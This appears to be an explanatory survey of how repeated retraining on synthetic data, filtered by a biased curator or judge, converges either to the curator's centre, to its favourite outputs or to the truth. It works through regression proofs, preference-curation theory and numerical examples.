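# Does repeated retraining on data chosen by a biased curator converge to the curator's belief or to the truth?

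## The retraining loop, the curator and the question

Generative models learn from large collections of text, images or code and then produce more of the same. Developers increasingly train new models on material produced by earlier ones, called synthetic data. Usually a person, a set of automatic tests or another model first discards some of this data, and the next model learns from the rest. After enough rounds, a model's knowledge depends heavily on whoever or whatever selected the data. The question is where this sequence of models ends up when the selection is wrong in the same direction every time.

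Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, describe one round of the process as "generate-verify-retrain". The current model generates a batch of samples, and a filter accepts or rejects each one. The developer fits a new model to the accepted samples, and that model generates the next batch. Researchers also call the filter a verifier, a discriminator or a judge, and the word *curator* covers all of these.

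Programming supplies the most clear-cut curators. To train a coding agent, a model that edits software over many steps, developers collect attempts at a set of programming tasks and keep the attempts whose final code passes the tests. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call this a standard method and give an idea of how much it discards: in one collection of about 25,000 attempts, 61 per cent failed. Discarding them paid off. A model that learned from 5,000 successful attempts went on to solve 30.9 per cent of the problems in a benchmark, while one that learned from the same 5,000 plus 5,000 failures solved 28.5 per cent. (The attempts came from a stronger teacher model, so this was half a loop: the student never trained on its own work.)

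Many tasks have no tests to pass, and for these a judge model often selects the training data. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese language models, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write worked answers and then grade them from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. Only answers with the top mark on all five went into training, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). An error that gpt-oss-120b makes when writing and fails to recognise when grading would get through this filter.

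*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, contains a fuller version of the loop. The developers had their model attempt each question four times and kept attempts that passed both an answer check and a critic model's review of the reasoning. They then retrained a fresh copy from an earlier checkpoint on the resulting set of about a million examples. They ran the cycle once and found that sufficient, so questions about the hundredth round are partly theoretical, at least within a single project. The loop can also arise across projects without anyone planning it. Users of the image generator Midjourney see four pictures for each request and enlarge the one they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the enlarged pictures enter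 JourneyDB, a dataset on which later models can train.

The Midjourney user applies a relative threshold, keeping the best of four images even when all four are poor. A test suite applies an absolute threshold, keeping every sample that passes and no others. Most of the theory also assumes that the curator's standards stay fixed across rounds. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, instead let users' tastes shift as they see more model output.

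### What happens with no filter

Retraining without a curator is the natural baseline. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses its simplest case. Real data come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The first estimate of the mean is the average of n real observations. The model then draws n new samples from a normal distribution centred on that estimate, takes their average as the next estimate, and repeats the process.

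On average, each estimate equals the one before it. Each round adds an independent sampling error with variance 1/n, so the total variance after T rounds is T/n. With 100 samples a round, the typical error is 0.1 after the first round and 1 after the hundredth, by which time the estimate is no more reliable than a single real observation. Xu and his co-authors describe this as a random walk. Yi and colleagues make the same point in terms of the average update, which without a filter is the identity map, meaning that it leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimate therefore has no tendency to move back towards the truth or towards any other value. Bigger batches slow the walk (if the batch doubles every round, the total variance never exceeds 2/n), but the estimate then stays near its starting point and does not improve.

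This wandering is one form of *model collapse*, the loss of quality or variety when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. The best-known account is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases at the edges of the data. In late collapse, its distribution looks little like the original and often has much less variety. Shumailov and colleagues attribute this mainly to finite samples, because a rare event missing from one batch is missing from everything afterwards. They also proved that when the model re-estimates both the mean and the spread of a normal distribution from batches of fixed size, the spread shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse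 to Improvement*, found a milder result for a simple model of next-word prediction. With n samples in every round, the error climbs to n times its starting value, which is the error of an estimate from a single word.

It is unclear how much of this threatens real systems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and counted eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They also re-examined the result on normal distributions and found that the growing distance comes from the mean drifting away, not from the vanishing spread. They argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume that developers delete all their old data each round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, but the theory has moved towards prevention. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse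 Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that when old data accumulate, any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, eventually brings the estimate to the truth. None of these results involves a curator with views of its own.

### Consistent bias and random error

The *truth*, θ*, is the parameter that produced the original real data. The *curator's centre*, θ_c, is the parameter around which the acceptance rule is symmetric. The curator's *bias* is the distance between the two, |θ* − θ_c|, and its *strictness* is how narrow the acceptance rule is.

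The definitions come, with small changes, from Yi and colleagues, whose curator accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what θ_c would predict. The curator gives only a yes or a no for each sample. "Belief" is shorthand for the centre that these decisions imply, so the curator need not be able to state θ_c, and a program acting as curator need not hold opinions in any ordinary sense.

Settling the dispute over where the loop ends requires distinguishing a consistent bias from a random error. If a curator rejects samples by tossing a coin, the accepted samples have the same average as the rejected ones, up to chance, and the only effect is a smaller batch. If the curator's centre varies from round to round but is right on average, it pushes the estimate up in some rounds and down in others, and over many rounds these errors largely cancel. But if the centre is in the same wrong place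 every round, the curator keeps pulling the estimate toward that place, and the errors don't cancel. A larger batch doesn't help, because it only makes the measurement of the wrong average more precise.

Yi and colleagues make the separation exact by splitting the expected squared error after one round into three parts: the noise from generating a finite batch, which shrinks as the batch grows; the part of the first model's sampling error that survives the filter; and the systematic shift due to the curator's bias. Filtering can reduce the second part while increasing the third, so a slightly biased curator may still improve a poor model in the first round.

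The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart in practice because the usual measures of a curator's quality combine them. Slinko and colleagues had a critic model label the individual steps of coding attempts and compared its labels with their own on 444 steps. The critic agreed with them 59 per cent of the time and caught 28 per cent of the steps they considered harmful. These figures don't show whether it missed harmful steps at random or mostly missed one type of mistake. Random misses would weaken the filter, whereas consistently missing one type would let the same mistake through in every round, giving the model repeated chances to learn it.

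### Fixed points and contractions

Each round of the loop turns the current estimate x into a new estimate, which on average is T(x). A *fixed point* of the map T is a value p with T(p) = p, so a round leaves it unchanged on average. If the loop settles and T has no sudden jumps, it settles at a fixed point.

Some maps always settle when applied repeatedly. One example is the rule "move halfway to c", or T(x) = c + (x − c)/2. With c = 0 and a start at 1, the estimates run 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, and after ten rounds they are within 0.001 of zero. From a start at −40, they also approach zero but take a few more rounds to get as close. This map is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. The *contraction factor*, ρ, is one half here.

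The contraction mapping theorem, which Stefan Banach stated in 1922, covers every map of this kind. Suppose there is a number ρ below 1 such that

|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ ρ |x − y| for all x and y.

Then T has exactly one fixed point p, and repeating T from any start x₀ leads to it, with

|xₖ − p| ≤ ρᵏ |x₀ − p| after k rounds.

The theorem also requires a space without gaps, such as the real line. There cannot be two fixed points, because T would leave both where they are and so could not bring them closer together. The same factor ρ, below 1, must work for every pair of points. The map x + 1/x, for x of 1 or more, brings every pair of points closer together, but the factor approaches 1 as x grows. This map has no fixed point, and applying it repeatedly gives values that grow without limit.

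A contraction also keeps sampling noise from accumulating without limit, as it did in the unfiltered estimate. If each round halves the distance to p and adds an error of variance 1/n, the variance levels off at 4/(3n) instead of growing to T/n after T rounds, as it would without the contraction.

If retraining is a contraction, the theorem implies that the final result does not depend on the starting point. When no fresh real data enter after the first round, the original data affect the loop only through the first model, which is the starting point. The original data therefore do not affect the final result, and any information about the truth that survives must come in through the curator or the design of the model. The theorem does not specify where p lies. That depends on what the curator accepts and on how the developer fits the next model to it.

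### A running example

This example adds a curator to the unfiltered case, with the same noise, and is simple enough to work out by hand. The model generates samples from a normal distribution with mean m, the current estimate, and standard deviation 1. The truth is 1 and the curator's centre is 0, so the curator's bias is 1, as large as the noise in a single sample. The curator keeps only the samples within a distance w of 0. This is an absolute threshold, and a smaller w makes it stricter. The next estimate is the mean of the kept samples. This setup amounts to a one-dimensional case of the regression problem that Yi and colleagues study.

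If the batch is so large that sampling error disappears, one round is the map

T(m) = m + [φ(w + m) − φ(w − m)] / [Φ(w − m) − Φ(−w − m)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. The denominator is the share of samples that the curator accepts.

Suppose the first model is right, with m = 1. A strict curator with w = 1 accepts 48 per cent of its output, and the mean of the accepted samples, 0.28, becomes the next estimate. With w = 2 the curator accepts 84 per cent and the next estimate is 0.72. With w = 3 it accepts 98 per cent and the estimate falls only to 0.94.

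In this set-up, the developer treats the accepted samples as an ordinary sample and doesn't correct for the rejected ones. Each new model's standard deviation is reset to 1, even though the samples it learned from are less spread out than that.

Such a loop could end in four ways. The estimate may settle on the curator's centre, 0 in the example, as Yi and colleagues proved for linear regression. The model may lose its variety and produce only the curator's favourite outputs, as Ferbach and colleagues proved for a curator who picks among samples by a fixed score. The loop may reach the truth, 1, because a filter can be wrong about a lot and still steer the model correctly. Or the end point may depend on the model's assumptions about the shape of the data, and need not be either the curator's centre or the truth.

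## The case that the estimate settles on the curator's belief

Convergence to the curator's centre, θ_c, is the simplest outcome to prove. Yi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) proved that in linear regression, repeated filtering and refitting brings the estimate to θ_c from any starting point.

### The regression model and the filter

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of p inputs, x. In the model that Yi and colleagues analyse, real data follow

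y = xᵀθ* + ξ,

where θ* is a list of p weights, xᵀθ* multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, and ξ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The developer fits the first set of weights, θ̂⁰, to n₀ real observations by ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared prediction error. To make synthetic data, the developer chooses new inputs, computes the current model's predictions and adds fresh noise of the same size σ.

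The curator has some outside knowledge, namely that the true weights lie within a distance r of θ_c. It accepts a pair (x, y) if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. The left side is the gap between y and the prediction from the curator's centre, and the right side is the largest gap that the curator tolerates. Weights within r of θ_c can shift a prediction by at most r‖x‖, and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The average size of the noise is about 0.8σ, but the curator may not know σ, so σ_c is a guess.

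The curator's knowledge is vague here, but it is true. Yi and colleagues assume that θ* does lie within r of θ_c, so a developer who could ask the curator for a range would get a correct answer. The developer gets only acceptances and rejections, though, and the loop turns them into a single value in the middle of the range. (The proof of convergence never uses this assumption. The estimate would go to θ_c even if the truth lay far outside the range.)

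### From p dimensions to one

In ordinary data, each observation depends on all the weights, which makes the loop hard to analyse. Yi and colleagues avoid this by choosing the synthetic inputs. They take p perpendicular unit vectors and use each one as the input repeatedly. The response to an input v_j then depends on the estimate only through its component in that direction, v_jᵀθ̂. The acceptance rule keeps responses within r + σ_c of v_jᵀθ_c, and least squares averages the accepted responses in each direction. The developer keeps generating until every direction has the same number of accepted samples. Yi and colleagues compare the directions to topics such as politics, economics, sport and mathematics, which a developer might curate separately.

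The regression therefore splits into p copies of the running example, each with w = (r + σ_c)/σ. For instance, if σ = 1, a curator with r = 1.2 and σ_c = 0.8 has w = 2. This curator's centre is 0, so it knows that the truth lies between −1.2 and 1.2, which is correct, since the truth is 1.

### Why each round moves the estimate towards the centre

Take one direction, and write μ for the current estimate and [a, b] for the interval that the curator accepts. The accepted samples follow a normal curve with mean μ, without the parts below a and above b, which statisticians call a truncated normal distribution. The next estimate is the average of n such samples, which equals T(μ) plus a sampling error. Here T(μ), the mean of the truncated distribution, is the running example's map written for any interval and any σ:

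T(μ) = ∫ₐᵇ x e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²) dx ÷ ∫ₐᵇ e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²) dx.

The sampling error averages zero and shrinks as n grows, so the long-run behaviour depends on T. If μ moves slightly, how far does T(μ) move? Differentiating the exponential with respect to μ multiplies it by (x − μ)/σ². Applying the quotient rule and cancelling the terms in μ leaves

T′(μ) = (E[X²] − E[X]²)/σ² = Var(X)/σ²,

where X is an accepted sample. The slope of T is the share of the original variance that survives the filter. Cutting the tails off a normal distribution always reduces its variance, so the slope lies between 0 and 1. If the filter removes a fifth of the variance, two nearby estimates end the round a fifth closer together.

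A contraction needs a single factor below 1 that works everywhere. For an interval of fixed width, the surviving variance is greatest when the interval has μ at its middle. If μ lies to one side, the accepted samples bunch towards that side and vary less. The largest slope, and so the contraction factor, is therefore

ρ = Var(Z given |Z| ≤ half the width of the interval in units of σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For w = 2 this is 0.77.

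The appendix by Yi and colleagues contains a misprint at this step. The ends of the interval, measured from the truth, are α and β, and the printed formula for ρ uses (α + β)/2 where the correct term is the half-width, (β − α)/2. In the running example with w = 2, the ends are −3 and 1, and the printed formula gives ρ = 0.29. That can't be an upper limit on the slope, because the slope at the truth is 0.62. Using the half-width gives the correct value, 0.77. The theorem still holds, because the mistake affects only the printed constant.

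T(μ) equals μ only if the noise in the accepted samples averages zero. Since a normal curve is symmetric, this happens only when a and b are equally far from μ, so the only fixed point is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. By the acceptance rule, that midpoint is the curator's centre. The truth doesn't appear in the formula for T, which depends only on the current estimate, the noise and the two ends of the interval.

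### Starting from the truth

Suppose the first model in the running example is exactly right, with m = 1, and the curator accepts samples between −2 and 2. The model's samples spread evenly around 1, but the accepted range is centred on 0, so the curator rejects the 16 per cent of samples above 2 and only the 0.1 per cent below −2. The accepted batch therefore averages 0.72.

The developer takes 0.72 as the new estimate and generates new samples around it, with the standard deviation reset to 1. Ten per cent of these samples lie above 2 and 0.3 per cent lie below −2. The curator removes them, and the average falls to 0.53. The next estimates are 0.40, 0.31 and 0.24, and after ten rounds the estimate is 0.06. The estimate stops falling only at 0, where the curator rejects 2.3 per cent of the samples on each side.

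The estimate drifts away from the true value of 1 even though 1 always lies well inside the range the curator accepts. The curator sees only individual samples, and it rejects the highest ones from a model with mean 1, which lowers the mean at the next refit. The effect of one round is limited, but it accumulates because each refit restores the full noise and so gives the model a new upper tail for the curator to cut.

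The pass rate would mislead a developer who watched nothing else, because it measures agreement with the curator. In this example, it rises in every round while the estimate gets worse. The curator accepts 84 per cent of samples when the model is right, 90 per cent a round later, 92 per cent after that and eventually 95 per cent.

### The convergence theorem

The example ignores sampling error. Theorem 4.1 of Yi and colleagues includes it and covers all p directions together:

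E‖θ̂ᵏ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ̂⁰ − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nⱼ,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1, and nⱼ is the number of accepted samples per direction in round j. The left side is the expected squared distance from the curator's centre after k rounds. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit, this distance goes to zero.

In each round, the contraction multiplies the squared distance in any one direction by at most ρ². The new batch then adds sampling error with a variance of at most ρσ²/n, because the accepted samples have at most ρ times the original variance. Repeating this for k rounds gives the two terms of the theorem's bound. The first term is what remains of the starting squared distance, and it includes all the remaining influence of the original data. For w = 2, ten rounds reduce this term to at most 0.6 per cent of its starting value.

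The batches must grow because of the second term. With 100 accepted samples in every round and w = 2, the variance levels off at no more than about 0.02, so the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0 with a typical error of at most about 0.14. It stays much closer to the curator's centre than to the truth. To remove the fluctuation, the developer has to let the batch size grow without limit, but the growth can be as slow as the developer likes. Errors from early, small batches fade because each later round shrinks them.

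### Why the first rounds can still help

Filtering can still be useful. A first model trained on few real observations has a large sampling error, and if the curator's belief is roughly correct, pulling the estimate towards it reduces that error. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and they often accept some bias in return for an estimate that varies less.

Theorem 3.1 puts a size on each of the three parts of the error after one round. For a single direction, with n₀ real observations, n₁ accepted synthetic samples and errors in units of σ², they are approximately:

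- synthetic variance, m₂/n₁
- verification variance, m₂²/n₀
- verification bias, m₁² + m₁m₃/n₀

Before the round, the expected squared error was 1/n₀. The m's describe the noise in the samples the curator accepts when the model is exactly right. Its mean is m₁, its variance is m₂ and its third central moment, a measure of asymmetry, is m₃. If θ_c equals θ*, the filter cuts both tails equally, so m₁ and m₃ are zero. The full theorem sums over the p directions and replaces n₀ with a measure of how much information the real data contain about each one.

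The gain comes from the verification variance. The slope of T at the truth is m₂, which is below 1, so the filter shrinks the first model's sampling error by that factor, but it also introduces the verification bias.

The table applies this to the running example, with the curator's centre at three distances from the truth. The first estimate comes from 100 real observations, w is 2, and the synthetic batches are so large that their sampling error is negligible. The entries are expected squared errors, measured from the truth.

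| Curator's bias | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1 |

These rows correspond to the three outcomes that Yi and colleagues describe. With an unbiased curator, the estimate improves in every round and converges to the truth. Each round removes only about 23 per cent of the remaining distance, even with unlimited synthetic data, so convergence takes many rounds. Yi and colleagues stress that even a perfect curator and a very large batch do not give the right answer at once.

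With a bias of 0.2, the first round cuts the error by a fifth. The second round cancels the gain, and the error eventually reaches four times its starting value. The first-round gain also requires more than about 380 accepted synthetic samples. With only 100, the error would rise to 0.016. Yi and colleagues consider mild bias the most relevant case in practice because they regard a perfectly unbiased curator as unrealistic. With a bias of 1, the error is eight times larger after one round.

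As retraining continues, the squared error approaches the square of the curator's bias. Long-run retraining therefore beats the first model only if the curator's centre is closer to the truth than the first model typically is. That typical distance is 0.1 with 100 real observations and 0.01 with 10,000, so a curator who improves the model of a developer with little data can worsen the model of a developer with much more.

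Stopping early would keep the gain in the middle row. But to know when to stop, the developer has to measure the error against something other than the curator's verdicts, such as held-out real data. The developer can't tell from the loop itself, because the pass rate keeps rising after the error has started to rise again.

### Simulations and other filters

Yi and colleagues checked the one-round result on a regression with eight weights, all equal to 1. They used 100 real and 800 synthetic samples and varied the bias up to about 0.7 and the radius r from about 0.1 to 0.5. The theory closely predicted which combinations would reduce the error and which would increase it. In some of these combinations the bias exceeds r, which breaks the assumption that the truth lies within r of θ_c.

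They then ran the loop for 60 rounds with a bias of 1, steadily increasing the sample size from 100 to 5,500. The estimate converged to θ_c, not θ*, and converged faster when r was smaller. A bias of 1 is less noticeable here than in the running example because it is the total distance between two sets of eight weights. If spread evenly, it makes each weight wrong by only about 0.35, a third of the noise in a single observation. In a second run with no bias, filtered retraining did consistently better than unfiltered retraining.

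These simulations draw their data from the same linear model that the proof assumes, so they mainly confirm that the approximations are accurate. Yi and colleagues also ran two checks that relax parts of the set-up. In the first, they replaced the perpendicular inputs with random ones, and the estimate still moved to θ_c. In the second, they replaced the ball around θ_c that defines the curator's tolerance with two other shapes. One was an ellipsoid, which makes the curator stricter about some combinations of weights than others. The other was a diamond-shaped region, for which the tolerance depends on the largest single input. The estimate moved towards θ_c with both shapes.

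However, the fixed point is at θ_c because all three shapes are symmetric around it. In one dimension, the appendix also covers intervals with any two finite ends, for which the estimate converges to the midpoint. If a curator's best guess is 0 but they mind low values more than high ones and accept anything from −1 to 3, the estimate would converge to 1, which is the truth in the running example. The "belief" that the loop recovers is therefore the middle of the range the curator accepts, which matches their best guess only if they are equally tolerant in both directions.

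For random inputs, there is now a proof as well as a simulation, but only for an unbiased curator. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, let the inputs vary and centred the acceptance rule on the truth. They proved that if the accepted range is narrow enough relative to the noise, the first model's error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The synthetic rounds use the truth only through the acceptance rule, so the same mechanism should also pull an estimate towards a wrong centre. Their bounds don't establish this, because they assume the first model differs from the centre only by ordinary sampling error.

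With random inputs, unlike in the design with perpendicular inputs, the curator influences which inputs the next model learns from as well as which responses. Sheen and Zhou point out that if the model generates with little noise, the accepted samples come mostly from inputs where its prediction was already close to the curator's standard. With a biased curator, training would then include few of the inputs on which model and curator disagree, and the model would learn less about them.

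### What the proof takes for granted

The proof keeps the noise fixed at σ. A developer who instead estimated the spread from the accepted samples would produce a narrower model with each retraining.

In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analysed a loop of that kind, motivated by institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic records only against their own patients. The curator keeps a fixed share of the samples, those nearest to its target, and the developer re-estimates both the mean and the spread from all the data so far, including the original real data. If the loop starts near enough to the target, the mean still converges to it, as Yi and colleagues would predict, but the spread goes to zero. Fixed noise therefore matters less for where the mean goes than for whether the model keeps any spread.

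How fast the estimate moves also depends on the amount of noise, which Sheen and Zhou compare to a language model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. They found that when the noise is no larger than the curator's tolerance, one round leaves the error inherited from the first model at the same order of magnitude. Reductions in this error can still add up over many rounds, as they do in the running example. But a developer who generates at low temperature gives the curator few samples to reject, so the estimate may move very slowly.

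The model family is also correct by assumption. Real data come from a linear model, the developer fits a linear model, and both θ* and θ_c are settings that the developer's model can reach. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model, so "distance from the truth" has no obvious meaning there. Convergence to the curator's belief also depends on this assumption, because the estimate can settle at the curator's centre only if the developer's model can represent it.

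The developer also treats the accepted samples as a complete sample. Someone who knew the cut-off points could use a standard correction for truncated data, which estimates the mean before the filter removed the tails. In the running example, the corrected estimate after the first round would be 1, apart from sampling error. The correction would remove the pull towards 0 and the eventual error it causes, but it would also remove the early gain from the curator, because it only recovers the model that generated the data.

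The theorem assumes that the curator stays the same, a limitation that Yi and colleagues acknowledge. If a laboratory replaced its judge model halfway through, θ_c would jump, and the estimate would start moving towards the new centre. Because the starting point does not affect where the estimate settles, a biased curator does no permanent damage in this model. If an unbiased curator with the same w took over when the estimate had reached 0, the next ten rounds would bring it back to 0.94. This recovery depends on the noise staying fixed, since a model that had lost its variety would produce few samples near the truth for the new curator to accept.

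No real data enter after the first round. If they did, the next estimate would be fitted to a mixture of accepted samples and new observations, and T would no longer have its fixed point at θ_c.

Finally, the curator has to reject samples on both sides. Many real filters reject on only one. A grader with a pass mark, for example, rejects answers that score too low but none that score too high. Under such a rule, the slope of T is still below 1 everywhere, but it comes arbitrarily close to 1. T has no fixed point, and the estimate drifts in the favoured direction without limit.

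## The case that the model ends at whatever the curator likes best

With a one-sided filter, such as a pass mark, the estimate does not converge to a fixed value. In the running example, if the curator accepts every sample above 0, however large, and the model starts with a mean of 0, the curator keeps the upper half of the samples, which average 0.80. The developer resets the spread to 1 as before, and the next accepted batch averages 1.17, which is above the true value of 1. The estimate then rises to 1.40, 1.56 and, by the tenth round, 2.06. Starting with the correct mean would not prevent this, because one round would move the estimate from 1 to 1.29.

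The rise slows down as fewer samples fall below the cut-off (half in the first round, 2 per cent in the tenth). The estimate needs about 100 rounds to reach 3.1 and a million to reach 5.4, but it never stops. Yi and colleagues proved that with random batches, too, the estimate eventually passes every level. (Their theorem as printed sends the estimate to minus infinity for a lower cut-off. This must be a slip, since the mirror image of their proof for an upper cut-off gives plus infinity.)

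Unlike a two-sided filter, which marks where the curator thinks the data lie, a one-sided filter specifies only a direction the curator likes, and repeated retraining moves the model in that direction.

### Choosing one output from several

Ferbach and colleagues built a general theory of such preferences, using the Midjourney user as their example of a curator. The generator produces K samples, and the curator picks one of them, x, with probability proportional to e^(r(x)). The *reward* r(x) measures how much the curator likes x and is unrelated to the radius r in the regression model. When two outputs have rewards that differ by 3, the curator picks the one with the higher reward 95 per cent of the time. If the rewards differ by 0.1, that falls to 52.5 per cent.

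Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the model in round t gives to output x. For x to be the chosen output, it has to turn up in one of the K places, each with probability pₜ(x), and then win against K − 1 rivals. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the next model reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs exactly, so

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) H(x), where H(x) = E[ K e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + Σⱼ e^(r(xⱼ))) ].

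The sum runs over the rivals, and E averages over the rivals the model might generate. H(x) is a growth factor that is large for outputs the curator likes better than the usual rivals, and it never exceeds K.

With a large K, the denominator is close to K times the model's average of e^r. The growth factor is then e^(r(x)) divided by that average, which is the same for every x. Each round therefore multiplies the probability of x by e^(r(x)) and rescales, and after t rounds

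pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(t·r(x)).

The number of rounds multiplies the reward, so a faint preference becomes a strong one. If two outputs have rewards only 0.1 apart, the curator can barely tell them apart, but each round multiplies the odds in favour of the one with the higher reward by 1.105, and a hundred rounds multiply them by 22,000. When the curator has only two samples to choose from, the odds grow about half as fast in each round but still compound.

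The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fitting a chatbot to people's preferences. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of size β, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution is proportional to p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β). Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of curation match RLHF with β = 1/t. Each round therefore weakens the penalty, although nobody has written down a reward or chosen a penalty.

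### What survives in the limit

Suppose that the reward has an upper limit, and let r* be the lowest such limit for the first model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var is the variance across the current model's outputs. The gain is positive as long as the outputs differ in reward. Since the average can't rise above e^(r*), the gains must add up to a finite total, and so the variance has to shrink to zero. The share of outputs close to the top never falls, which forces the average all the way up to e^(r*).

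H(x) depends on x only through its reward, so two outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, while lower-reward outputs lose probability relative to higher-reward ones. If the first model gives the top-reward outputs a positive total probability, the limit is the first model's distribution, restricted to those outputs and rescaled. If the curator has a unique favourite, the limit puts all its probability on that output. If a coding model's curator distinguishes only between passing and failing the tests, the model in the limit writes all the passing programs that the first model could write, in their original proportions.

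The starting point matters here, as it did not for the contraction. An output that the first model never produces can't win a comparison, however much the curator would have liked it. (When the curator's tastes shift with exposure, Wei and colleagues found, an early advantage can also decide which output wins.)

In the running example, suppose the curator's reward is −x²/2, which is highest at 0, and training starts from the correct model. With a large K, the model after t rounds is a normal distribution whose mean and variance both equal 1/(1 + t). After nine rounds the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.32. The mean and standard deviation both go to zero, whereas the two-sided filter with a reset spread left a standard deviation of 1 around the curator's centre. Strictly, only the result on rising reward covers this case, because a normal distribution gives the single point 0 no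 probability. With the reward r(x) = x, which has no upper limit, the mean rises by 1 every round and there is no limiting distribution.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 by the pick-one-of-K rule. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, planes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward was designed not to favour any class, yet the class proportions became steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture than others.

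### Mixing in real data

Ferbach and colleagues proved two results for a loop that starts from the real distribution and adds a share α of real data in every round. The first is that the average of e^r stays above its value in the real data by at least

α²(1 − α) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

with the variance now taken over the real data. The truth is therefore not a fixed point unless the curator likes all real outputs equally. The second result limits the damage. If α is greater than 1 − 1/K, no output ever becomes more than α/(1 − K(1 − α)) times as common as it is in the real data. With four images to choose from and 90 per cent real data, that factor is 1.5. The guarantee is demanding, since with four images it needs more than 75 per cent real data, and the requirement rises with K.

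These bounds leave open whether the loop settles. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that it does when the share of real data is above the same threshold, because the update is then a contraction. It settles at a compromise between the real data and the curator's preference. Suppose that half of the real outputs are of type A, and that a curator choosing between an A and a B picks the A three times in four. With K = 2 and 60 per cent real data, A settles at 58 per cent of the output. With 10 per cent real data, which is below the threshold, A still settles in this simple case, at 90 per cent.

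In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two thirds real data kept the classes roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off.

### Believing in an average and preferring the tall

Two curators can push a model in the same direction for different reasons. Suppose a model draws human figures whose heights initially average 163 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. One curator believes the average height is 170 cm and accepts figures within 14 cm of that. The other prefers taller figures and accepts any above 163 cm. After every round, the developer resets the standard deviation to 7 cm.

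Both averages rise at first, so a developer watching only the direction could not tell the curators apart. With the curator who has a belief, the average is 166 cm after two rounds, 170 after ten, and still 170 after a hundred. With the curator who has a preference, it is 171, 177 and 184 at the same points. A quicker test is to show each curator a figure of 210 cm, which the one with the belief rejects as implausible and the one with the preference accepts.

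The way a developer asks for judgements can also turn a belief into a preference. A curator who thinks that people are 170 cm tall on average may well pick the figure closest to 170 cm when the developer shows several at a time and asks for the most plausible one. In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, the loop then ends with every figure at exactly 170 cm, although the curator never believed that everyone is that height. With the curator who prefers tall figures, the same procedure would leave only the tallest figures that the first model could draw.

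The two theories differ partly in how the model is retrained. If the developer copied the accepted figures exactly instead of resetting the spread, the first curator's accept-or-reject filter would have no effect after one round, because every later figure would pass and the average would stay at 165 cm. So the case that the model ends at what the curator likes best is strongest where the curator ranks outputs and the next model can reproduce whatever the curator picked. Yi and colleagues draw a related distinction between their work and reward maximisation, where a "good model" is whatever scores well and need not match the distribution that produced the data.

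### Several curators

Real curators disagree, but some kinds of disagreement make little difference. Zhao and colleagues let raters differ only by random variation around a shared reward. Without real data, the loop still ends at the outputs with the highest average reward. If two outputs tie for first place, both survive, but after even the smallest change in the reward of one, only the output with the higher reward eventually remains.

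Curators with different favourites raise the question of whose favourites survive. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, studied an owner and a public who filter in turn. The owner picks outputs by the e^r rule and trains the next model on them. The public then picks among the new model's outputs, by sharing or upvoting them, and its picks join the data for the next round. There are three outcomes:

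- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those survive.
- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive, and everything that just one side loves disappears.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and among these the ones that the public likes best.

The theorems assume fixed, continuous rewards, exact retraining and a dataset in which synthetic data eventually swamp the original.

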